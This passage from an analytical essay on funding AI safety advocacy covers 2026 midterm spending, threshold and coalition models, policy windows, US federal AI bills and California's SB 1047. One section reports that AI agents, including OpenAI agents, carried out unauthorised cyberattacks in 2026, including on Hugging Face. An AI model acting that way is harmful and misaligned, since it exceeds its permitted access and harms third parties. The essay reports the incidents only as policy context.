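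AI groups did not do much better elsewhere. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, and the side backed by crypto or AI super PACs lost nine of them. Groups focused on AI had spent money in nine of the 12 races, in some cases only in the primaries. Their candidates lost six of those nine and won two. In the remaining race, in North Carolina, AI groups had taken opposite sides.

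The safety camp won one of the races, in Colorado's 8th district, where Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated Gabe Evans after the Public First network spent $600,000 against Evans. Rutinel had also received $977,000 in the primary from You Can Push Back, a super PAC that supports AI regulation.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of campaign spending. All six losers were Republicans in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress. One national swing probably explains most of the losses, so they amount to far fewer than six independent tests. White's totals of $74.7 million spent on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones combine spending by both industries. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million of the losing total on a single Senate race in Ohio.

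A super PAC's win rate can also overstate its influence. Fairshake's spokesman said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the network won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of 18 competitive races. A super PAC that spent $100,000 supporting each of 90 candidates with a 99% chance of winning would expect to back about 89 winners without affecting any result. Even Fairshake's record in competitive races is about what a super PAC with no influence would get by choosing sides at random.

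Spending on safe seats can still make sense for a donor with goals other than winning the seat. White describes it as a way to reward loyalty and to raise the win rate that makes lawmakers fear the network. Any return comes later, when the winner decides how to vote.

### From a seat to a law

Neyman's model ends at the election result, but Dickens pointed out that the value of a win depends on how the representative changes the laws Congress passes and how much those laws reduce the risk. Neyman thought that a House member devoted to AI safety could direct some federal spending towards it, improve the safety provisions in wider AI bills and one day sponsor a major bill. The member might also go on to higher office. He roughly estimated that electing Bores would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by about 1 in 5,000, while stressing that this depended on his own views about AI. At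 $85,000 per point, each hundredth of a percentage point of risk removed would cost about $4.25 million. That figure depends mostly on the 1 in 5,000 estimate, which cannot be checked against vote counts.

The earlier example of a federal bill facing four hurdles allows a rough check of one of Neyman's routes. A bill with a 50% chance at each hurdle became 1.25 points more likely to pass when its chance in committee rose to 60%. Suppose that having Bores in the House would do this for a strong AI bill. Then an $85,000 gift that adds one point to his chance of winning adds 0.0125 points to the bill's chance of passing, and is worth giving if the law would do more than $680 million of good. If Lasher would raise the committee's chance to 57.5%, electing Bores instead adds only 2.5 points at that stage, and the law would have to do about $2.7 billion of good. But a member can work on many bills,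 and ten such opportunities over a career would lower the figure to about $270 million each.

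## Coalition size: how many backers a bill needs, and which

A House member who supports a bill still needs 217 other votes, and much of the work of finding them takes place outside Congress. Here, a coalition means the groups outside the legislature that back a proposal, such as companies, unions and charities, and a majority means the votes inside it. Advocates count both, but only the majority has legal force, so endorsements from outside groups are neither necessary nor sufficient for a bill to become law.

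A coalition's size can still produce a threshold effect in three ways. Legislators may wait until enough groups they trust have endorsed a bill, groups may wait for one another to endorse it, or one indispensable member may stay out.

### Legislators who wait for a signal

Few members of Congress have time to study a long bill on a technical subject, so many rely on the positions of groups they know. Suppose 40 undecided members all watch the same four organisations: a union federation, a civil liberties group, an AI safety group and a technology trade association. Each will support the bill once three of the four have endorsed it. The first two endorsements win no votes, and the third wins 40.

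An advocate who doesn't know what the groups will do faces a smoother curve. If each group has an even chance of endorsing, the bill has a 31% chance of winning the 40 votes. Securing one group raises that to 50%, securing two raises it to 75%, and securing three raises it to 100%. The curve would be smoother still if some members needed only one endorsement and others needed all four.

The kind of group matters as much as the number. Once a legislator knows that one AI safety group supports an AI safety bill, they learn very little more when nine similar groups sign the same letter. An endorsement from an industry trade association is better evidence that the bill will not provoke a fight.

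### Groups that wait for one another

Organisations also look at who else has backed a bill before they commit. The standard model of this comes from Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the model also applies to signing a letter of endorsement.

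Suppose ten groups are considering such a letter. One will sign unprompted, one needs to see a single signature first, one needs two, and so on up to a group that needs nine. The first signature brings the second, the second brings the third, and so on until all ten groups have signed.

Now suppose the group that needed three earlier signatures needs four instead. Three groups sign, and then the process stops, because every remaining group needs at least four signatures. The coalition shrinks from ten groups to three because one group became slightly more cautious.

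At that point, a fourth signature from any group would bring in all the rest, so a donor who persuades one hesitant group to sign gains seven signatures. Persuading the most reluctant group to accept eight signatures instead of nine would gain the donor nothing.

Granovetter also showed that average willingness is a poor guide to how many people will act. Take 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about four people act, but if it is 13, nearly everyone does, because enough people have very low thresholds to start the process. A survey that reported only average attitudes would not distinguish the two groups.

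The model is hard to use for prediction because nobody can observe the thresholds. It also counts every signature equally unless the modeller adds weights, as Granovetter did for friends. Unions probably care more about other unions' positions than about an AI company's.

### One member who can stop everything

Sometimes one particular backer matters more than the size of the coalition. Officials hold the veto points described earlier, but an outside group can have much the same power if enough legislators refuse to vote against it. If a bill needs the votes of seven Democratic senators who would never oppose the main union federation, recruiting a fiftieth safety group cannot make up for the federation's absence.

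Returns also look like a step when a coalition needs one particular member, but the remedy is different. Effort spent on everyone else achieves nothing until that member agrees, whereas almost any additional member helps when groups are waiting for one another.

### The 25 percent experiments

The best-known experimental evidence for a critical coalition size is *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), by Damon Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players were randomly paired, saw the same picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on a single name.

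The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. The old name survived when confederates made up less than about 25% of the group, but at 25% or more, a large majority of the other players switched. In one case, the difference between failure and success was a single confederate.

This is good evidence that a committed minority can overturn a convention abruptly, but the 25% figure is approximate. There were only ten groups, and one person in a group of 24 is about four percentage points. In the researchers' model, the tipping point is near 25% if people consider their last dozen interactions, and higher if they consider more.

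Legislatures are also very different from this game. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they earned money by agreeing. Members of Congress care which policy wins, and some gain by holding out against the majority. The players could adopt a new convention without a vote, but a quarter of the House is 109 members, who need 109 more to pass a bill.

The experiments are more relevant to habits that spread because people want to fit in. They might help explain how it becomes normal for AI companies to publish safety plans, or for members of a party to support AI regulation openly, but even in those cases a 25% threshold would be a guess.

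### Do larger coalitions win more often?

*Lobbying as a collective enterprise* (Heike Klüver, 2013) found that interest groups on the larger side of an issue tended to be more successful. The study covered 2,696 groups that lobbied on 56 European Union proposals. Klüver used text analysis to compare the groups' consultation responses with the European Commission's position before and after the consultation, and counted a group as successful if the Commission moved towards it. But Klüver's "coalitions" included everyone on the same side, whether or not they worked together, and the study measured success in changing the Commission's proposal, not the final law.

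Wiebke Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) studied groups that actively cooperated on 50 issues in five European countries. Diverse coalitions, which unite different kinds of interests, were more likely to succeed than coalitions of similar groups on issues that received much public attention, but less likely to succeed on obscure ones. Junk's explanation is that diverse groups find it harder to work together, but that policymakers value a sign of broad support when the public is watching.

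In *Prioritized Interests* (2020), Geoffrey Lorenz found something similar in the US Congress. He examined which groups lobbied for each bill and which bills committees chose to consider. Committees favoured bills whose supporters came from a wide range of interests, while the number of supporters and their campaign contributions had no consistent effect. This is the most relevant of the three studies for an AI bill, since most federal bills die in committee.

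Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 US policy issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found only a weak relationship between a side's resources and its success. This is partly because rich and poor groups often end up on the same side, which evens out the two sides' resources. On most of the issues, policy did not change.

None of this work shows a threshold. A rising average could come from thresholds that differ from bill to bill or from a gradual effect. The samples are also too small to settle the question. With 50 issues split evenly between narrow and diverse coalitions, a researcher could reliably detect a difference in success rates only if it were at least about 40 percentage points. Causation may also run the other way, because groups like to join campaigns that are already winning.

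The studies give an advocate a reason to prefer an unlikely ally to one who resembles its existing allies, at least on a prominent issue. By 2026, AI was prominent enough for this to apply.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, the bipartisan draft whose three-year preemption period came up earlier. Discussion drafts invite comment before sponsors formally introduce a bill. This one offered each side something it wanted:

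- **For supporters of regulation:** developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks, hire independent auditors to check that they complied and pay up to $1 million a day for violations. A federal testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would license the auditors.
- **For opponents of state regulation:** during the three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use the models.

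The sponsors had chosen their partners for balance. Three Republicans and three Democrats backed the release, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). They were the two sponsors, Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters.

Opposition began before the final text was released. Earlier that week, Americans for Responsible Innovation had started advertising in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws, Roll Call reported. On the day of the release, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy (2026), a Democratic group led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, declined to support the draft, saying it did "not meet the enormity of the moment".

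By June 10 the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union had also opposed the preemption clause, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk but opposed preemption too. The industry welcomed only part of the proposal. The head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, praised the research funding and international standards but did not mention the audits, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

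Republican leaders were no keener. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he would look to Brett Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Trahan told reporters on June 9 that something needed to happen that year, Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported. But many observers doubted the draft would get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026).

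The speed of the rejection could reflect one of Granovetter's cascades in reverse, with each refusal making the next one easier. The groups could equally have all disliked the same clause and decided separately. Americans for Responsible Innovation had clearly made up its mind beforehand, and the commission said it had spent months consulting outside organisations. The order of the announcements doesn't show which explanation is right.

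Seven weeks later, the same six members introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It kept the audits and added tiers of requirements based on a developer's size. It still set a single national standard, but one that sounds narrower than a freeze on all laws about AI development. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) described the standard as covering transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk.

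The change partly won over some critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was warmer than the group's response in June. But the change had not brought in more members of Congress by early September, when LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed six sponsors and no action since the House referred the bill to committee on July 23. That is weak evidence of failure, since Congress is usually away for most of August.

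Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published at the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the midterms concerned electricity costs. By early December neither the Great American AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act had become law. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends in early January will die, and its sponsors will have to start again.

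### Too few backers, or the wrong ones?

The draft's support on the floor is unknown because no chamber ever voted on it, though it had only six known supporters of the 218 it needed. Several people who could stop it on their own, or nearly so, had shown little interest.

The distinction matters because the two problems call for different spending. Let *q* be the chance that leaders allow a vote, and *p* the chance that the bill wins if they do. Suppose a campaign can raise either one by 10 percentage points:

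| Problem | *q* | *p* | Chance of passing the House | Gain from raising *q* | Gain from raising *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gatekeeper is missing | 10% | 60% | 6% | 6 points | 1 point |
| Votes are missing | 90% | 10% | 9% | 1 point | 9 points |

If a bill lacks votes, a donor should pay for broad recruitment, such as advertising in many districts and grants to groups that can reach undecided members. If it lacks a gatekeeper's support, the same money does much more good if spent on learning what that one chair or party leader wants and redrafting the bill to provide it, and advertising is a poor way to do that.

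The better-supported explanation for June is that the draft lacked the support of particular members. Four of its six backers sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, but the chair did not back it, and the majority leader had pointed to the chair. Lieu, a member of the Democratic leadership, said that the commission spoke only for itself, but its refusal to back the draft showed other Democrats that supporting it would mean disagreeing with their party's AI specialists.

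A less contested part of the draft would have given CAISI a basis in law. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would also do this, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June. Having only a small group of backers evidently did not stop the committee from approving a provision that nobody important opposed. Yet the unanimous committee vote did not lead to a floor vote that summer. That again suggests that leaders' priorities mattered more than the number of supporters, although a crowded election-year calendar may explain some of the delay.

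However, the number of backers can influence gatekeepers. A chair has little reason to schedule a bill they expect to fail, so a campaign that raises *p* may raise *q* too. Sponsors can also bypass a gatekeeper by petition, but here they would have needed 212 more members, whereas consent from a handful of people would have made the petition unnecessary.

The harder problem was that the missing members wanted opposite things. Scalise supported preemption, and the unions and safety groups opposed it. Suppose that with preemption the bill has a 40% chance of getting a vote and a 30% chance of winning it, which gives it a 12% chance of passing. Dropping the clause might raise the chance of winning to 50% by bringing in more Democrats, but halve the chance of a vote to 20%. The bill would then have more supporters but only a 10% chance of passing. Solving this takes a text that both sides can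 accept or a change in who holds the positions of power, rather than more recruitment.

In the Senate, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was working on an AI safety bill with just two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee and Thune was the majority leader, so their agreement would have given the bill the backing of two people who could have blocked it. It would still have needed 60 votes and the support of a president who remained opposed to regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

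The Democratic victory in November changes which members are indispensable. In January, Democrats will take control of the agenda from Guthrie, Scalise, Cruz and Thune. Lieu said in June that his commission would have a framework ready for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, by the end of the year. Lieu has also sponsored a broad AI package with Obernolte, according to PYMNTS (2026), so he is willing to work with Republicans on AI. A donor who spent the summer trying to win over Guthrie has now gained much less than one who helped Trahan, the unions and the safety groups agree on a text.

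## Policy windows: thresholds that move with time

The effort needed to pass a bill can change within weeks while its text stays the same. An accident, a scandal or an election may win over legislators whom advocates had failed to persuade for years. A policy window, an idea from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), is a limited period in which a proposal needs much less effort than usual to pass.

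### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on health and transport, to find out why government took up some subjects and ignored others. His starting point was the "garbage can" theory of organisations. In that theory, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains, problems, solutions, participants and chances to decide exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. Kingdon reduced the mixture to three streams:

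- Problems: conditions that officials have come to think they should do something about, often after a disaster.
- Proposals: ideas that specialists draft, criticise and revise, sometimes for decades.
- Politics: elections, changes of leadership and what politicians believe the public wants.

Each stream moves at its own pace. Specialists may spend ten years refining a scheme for auditing AI companies while nobody in power sees a problem, or an accident may alarm Congress when no workable scheme exists. A window opens when the streams meet. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an often fleeting opportunity to join them. The people who join them, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, usually already have a solution and are waiting for a problem that suits it.

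Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that policy options must exist before a window opens, because policymakers' attention often moves to another problem before anyone has time to develop options from scratch. They add that many windows open, but most close before anyone uses them.

Kingdon was writing about agendas, so a window in his sense gets a proposal serious consideration, but the proposal may still lose the vote. Advocates also need to know how much the window has changed the expected vote count.

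### Scheduled and unscheduled windows

Some windows open on known dates. A new Congress begins every second January, and some laws expire unless Congress renews them. Congress has also passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than six decades, and legislators often attach unrelated provisions to it because few want to be responsible for its failure. These provisions can become law even if the president vetoes the bill. In December 2020 Trump vetoed it, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for online platforms, and Congress overrode the veto.

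The timing of accidents and scandals is unpredictable. The blog post *Policy Windows* cites Michael Howlett's 1998 study of predictable and unpredictable policy windows in Canadian federal politics.

Advocates and their opponents can both prepare for a scheduled window, as they could for the 2025 budget bill that carried the AI moratorium. In late 2025 House Republican leaders tried to add a preemption clause to that year's defence bill and gave up in December. An unscheduled window favours whoever has a draft and a list of contacts ready when the news breaks.

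### What an event does to the next dollar

The Senate bill from the earlier example needs 60 votes. The vote count has a standard deviation of 3, and each additional expected vote costs $1 million. At 50 expected votes, another $1 million raises the chance of passing by 0.09 percentage points. If an accident raises the expected count to 57, another $1 million raises the chance by 9.4 points, about 100 times as much.

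The increase depends on several things besides the size of the event:

| What happens | Points added by the next million |
|---|---|
| No event, 50 expected votes | 0.09 |
| Event raises the count to 57 | 9.4 |
| Event raises the count to 57 and the standard deviation to 6 | 6.1 |
| Event raises the count to 66 | 1.3 |
| Event raises the count to 57, but it has fallen to 51 when the money takes effect | 0.25 |

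A shock usually makes votes harder to predict, which somewhat lowers the value of the money. A very large shock can make the money nearly irrelevant, since a bill with 66 expected votes will probably pass without it. In the last row, a donor takes six months to approve a grant while support falls by a vote a month, and the money achieves about a fortieth of what it would have if given immediately.

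If advocates were much less sure of the vote count, the window would matter less. With a standard deviation of 10, the same seven votes raise the value of the next million only from 2.5 to 3.9 points.

### Evidence that policy moves in jumps

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that a small group of officials and interested companies usually runs a policy area, with little attention from anyone else. This arrangement keeps policy stable for long periods, until critics change how people see the subject and find a committee, court or state government willing to take it up. Then policy can change very quickly.

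One of their main cases was civilian nuclear power, which had broad official support in the 1950s and lost most of it by the 1970s. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a memorable event that gets much of the credit for the change.

Budgets are a better test of this theory than counts of new laws, because a legislature can raise or cut spending by any amount, while a bill always passes all at once. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues compared annual changes in public spending in several Western democracies. Most of the changes were very small, but a few were enormous. Very large changes were far more common than they would be on a bell curve, where a change at least five standard deviations from the average occurs less than once in a million cases.

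The pattern held in both presidential and parliamentary systems. Differences between countries matched what Jones and colleagues expected from institutional friction, the difficulty a government has in reaching a decision. This fits the earlier argument about veto points. Where many people can block a change, pressure for it may have no visible effect for years, and policy then has a long way to move once the last of them gives in.

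Baumgartner and colleagues interviewed advocates between 1999 and 2002 for the previously mentioned study of 98 US lobbying issues. Policy did not change at all on about 60% of the issues, but when it did change, it usually changed substantially. A donor who reviews a group's achievements after two or three years should therefore expect to find no policy change in most cases, even if the group is doing good work.

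Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, but even a share that small could matter to a donor. If half of all campaigns succeed, a factor that explains 5% of the variation corresponds to a success rate of about 61% for the better-funded half and 39% for the rest. The share explained by resources would also be low if money mattered a great deal during policy windows but those windows were rare.

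None of these studies shows that advocates cause the jumps. Budgets rise suddenly after wars and recessions whether or not anyone has lobbied for the increase.

### Saving for a window or preparing for one

Even if money is worth 100 times more during a policy window, saving it until one opens may not be best, because a group that has never met the undecided senators cannot spend $4 million well in six weeks. The group can instead pay for staff, contacts and a finished draft beforehand.

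Suppose a donor has $4 million for the 60-vote bill. There is a 50% chance that within two years some event will raise the expected count from 50 to 57 for a few weeks. The Senate votes during the window if it opens and at the end of the two years if it does not. The donor can choose among three plans:

- Spend everything now. Each million wins one vote, but half of the new support fades before the Senate votes.
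- Save everything, and spend it only if the window opens. Without preparation, each million then wins half a vote.
- Spend $1 million now on preparation, which wins no votes by itself, and save the rest. If the window opens, each of the other three millions wins a full vote.

With no spending, the bill has a 15.9% chance of passing if the window opens and almost none if it does not. The table shows how much each plan adds to the chance of passing, averaged over both possibilities.

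| Plan | Chance of passing if the window opens | Points added on average | Average spending | Points per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend now | 36.9% | 10.7 | $4 million | 2.7 |
| Save | 36.9% | 10.5 | $2 million | 5.3 |
| Prepare, then save | 50.0% | 17.1 | $2.5 million | 6.8 |

Spending now and saving achieve almost the same result, but the donor who saves still has $4 million half the time. Preparing achieves the most, and it does best per dollar because the window is fairly likely. If the chance of a window were below about 29%, saving would add more per dollar, since the $1 million for preparation is spent whether or not the window opens.

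The figures for fading support and unprepared spending are made up, and a donor would need to estimate both. The calculation also understates the case for preparation, because it counts the whole cost of staff and contacts against one window when they can serve several. Donors who wait instead need a good alternative use for the saved money if no window comes, and groups may lose experienced people in the meantime.

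Political scientists who study windows also tend to stress preparation. Georg Winkel and Sina Leipold, quoted in *Policy Windows*, write that advocates must prepare in advance the arguments that link a proposal to the moment. This costs little compared with advertising, so a donor can often fund it for several proposals at once.

### Are windows visible only afterwards?

Researchers who study policy windows often start with a policy that changed and look back for the moment when a problem, a proposal and favourable politics came together. They will nearly always find one, because a law cannot pass without something of each. If a window is defined only as the period before a success, advocates cannot recognise one in advance, and advice to wait for one is useless.

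Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, argues that crises are now the most common occasions for cross-party lawmaking. His examples are large infrastructure and semiconductor laws and the first major gun safety law in decades, all passed by the Congress that met after the January 6 attack and the start of the COVID pandemic. But his examples are all successes and leave out the crises after which Congress did nothing.

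In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The following April, a Senate amendment to extend background checks won 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. In May 2022, another gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, and a month later the Senate passed a more modest gun bill by 65 to 33. An advocate would have had good reason to see a policy window after either shooting, but only the second led to a new federal gun law.

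The objection is strongest against accidents. The start of the next Congress is known in advance, and a donor can prepare for it without any theory of windows. Even after an accident, some signs appear before the vote, such as new co-sponsors from the other party or a leader promising floor time. A donor only has to estimate how many votes the event has moved and how long they are likely to stay moved, not decide whether a window is "open". Those estimates will often be wrong, as they would have been in early 2013, and the calculation should include the chance of error.

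### The hacking incidents of 2026

AI systems carried out unauthorised cyberattacks between July and September 2026, including attacks by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Such attacks might open a policy window, and legislators quickly connected them to their bills.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI. They wrote that hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any remaining doubt about the danger, Solender reported on September 15. The next day, three Republicans and seven Democrats in the House urged their leaders to act on these "warning shots" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Lieu and Foushee signed alongside Trahan and Obernolte, whose draft their commission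 had declined to support in June.

This is good evidence that the incidents gave legislators an argument, but weaker evidence that they changed votes. The ten were already leading voices on AI in the House, and a bill also needs support from other members. The ten also asked for action in general without choosing one bill. The incidents were not the only new development either, since Solender dates several of the cross-party efforts to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly of existential risks from their companies' products.

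In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and many proposals, but the politics were unfavourable. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the concern a hoax. Roll Call reported that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, and that no bill seemed to have a critical mass of support. The House then recessed until after the election.

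On September 29 Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord came soon after the incidents, but it could as easily have been a response to the employees' warnings or an attempt to head off a law. By early December the incidents had led to letters, speeches and new drafts, but no federal law regulating frontier AI.

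### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. How much this helps AI legislation depends partly on why they think they won.

In a letter released on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, named AI safety as one of three priorities on which Democrats must show they can deliver before the next presidential election (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), described AI as a newly prominent issue and expected it to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

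Transformer's view of the voting is more convincing. In his letter, Hickenlooper himself mentions wins in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, where Democrats had not won Senate races in decades. A swing that wide suggests general discontent with the president's party. But politicians act on what they believe about voters. Most voters in an October Reuters poll wanted new rules for AI and thought the government was not taking the risks seriously enough, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). A Democrat who wants to regulate AI can now point to both the poll and the election.

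### What changes in January

Democrats had 47 Senate seats in the old Congress, and Hickenlooper wrote that they could hold as many as 56. If every Democrat and three Republicans would support a strong AI safety bill, a gain to 56 seats would raise its expected vote count from 50 to 59. With a standard deviation of 3 votes, the next million dollars would then add 13 percentage points to its chance of getting 60 votes, about 140 times as much as before the election.

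But the bill also needs Trump's signature. That million adds 1.3 percentage points to its chance of becoming law if there is a 10% chance he would sign it, and 0.13 points if there is a 1% chance. If he vetoed it, an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With 59 expected votes in the Senate, the bill has a 0.4% chance of reaching 67 there, and another million adds 0.6 points to that chance, without accounting for the House vote.

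A crisis could change this. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that legislation was much more likely than people expected. Reuters, however, described the odds for any AI legislation as steep while Trump is in office. In the example, a further event that moved five more senators would raise the count to 64. The next million would then add 9.4 points to the chance of reaching 67, about 16 times as much as without the event.

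Congress can do several things without the president's signature. From January, Democratic chairs can schedule bills and call witnesses. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. Hickenlooper suggested a Senate select committee on AI, and Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan one in the House, according to Solender. A select committee could draft a bill in time for the next crisis, but it could also become one more body whose approval a bill needs.

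Senate Democrats must also choose their leader, and Chris Van Hollen is challenging Chuck Schumer. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026) describes how AI became part of the contest. In reply to Hickenlooper, Van Hollen promised to move bipartisan AI bills, create a joint committee of both houses and seek mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies. Schumer's spokesperson said that Democrats were preparing an ambitious agenda for January.

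A tracker cited by Giella listed 16 senators for Schumer, six for Van Hollen, three against Schumer but not backing anyone else, and about 31 undecided. If 56 senators vote, the winner needs 29. With so few voters and so many undecided, a few people with access might affect who reaches that threshold. But both candidates promise AI legislation, so the choice between them may matter little for AI policy.

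### The bills waiting for January

Dozens of AI bills were before Congress in mid-September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The main proposals on frontier models differ in who would check the models and what states could do:

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits and incident reports under a single national standard | With two House committees |
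| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Require safety frameworks and incident reports, with emergency power to stop dangerous models; let states go further | Outline, November 19 |
| AI evaluation bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI | Sponsors sought a vote in September |
| "Kill switch" bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require a shutdown mechanism and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Sponsors sought support in September |
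| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Build on an earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability | Text unpublished in September |

The SAFE AI Act is the newest. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes both Jacobs and Beyer citing recent AI incidents. The sponsors say the bill would set minimum standards that states can exceed, which avoids the clause that turned unions and safety groups against the June draft. They are still seeking comments on the text, so a group that can offer precise wording now may influence it with far less effort than after the bill reaches a committee.

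Trahan plans to push for independent testing and clearer liability in the new Congress. Zoe Lofgren, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, has promised "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation. According to LegiScan, the Science Committee is one of two committees that received the FRONTIER Act, so Lofgren's views could matter as much as those of the members who sponsor its successor.

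The defence bill is the most obvious way around the veto, and Mills also mentioned attaching AI rules to routine bills that must pass. By mid-October, the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Republicans still controlled both houses then. The first defence bill that Democrats will write from the start is the one for 2028, which Congress would normally finish in December 2027. Advocates who want an AI provision in it should have the text and a few committed members ready by the spring, when the armed services committees usually begin their drafts.

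## What a failed campaign leaves behind

Most of the AI bills waiting for January will probably fail. Advocates who lose still have a draft, contacts and sometimes a legislature willing to pass something milder a year later. A step-shaped model of returns leaves out these gains because it treats the effort behind a failed bill as wasted. The campaign may also have alarmed opponents who had not been paying attention.

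The expected return can include these leftovers. Let *L*(*x*) be the good that remains if a campaign fails after effort *x*. Then

*E*(*x*) = *F*(*x*) × *B* + (1 − *F*(*x*)) × *L*(*x*)

*L*, the value a losing campaign leaves behind, is negative if the defeat does more harm than good. Suppose the law is worth $500 million, and every million spent on a losing campaign leaves behind $1 million of value. For the 60-vote bill with a standard deviation of 3 votes, the next million spent at 50 expected votes adds about $0.5 million by raising the chance of passage and about $1 million in expected value left behind by a defeat. At 57 expected votes, it adds about $47 million and $0.8 million. The value left behind can therefore decide whether a long shot is worth funding, but it hardly matters for a close bill.

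California is the best case in AI policy for estimating *L*, because its governor vetoed a strong bill and signed a weaker one exactly a year later.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm.

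The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill needed only 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. Its supporters had also made concessions. Late amendments removed a proposed state division for frontier models and replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary statement of compliance, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047*.

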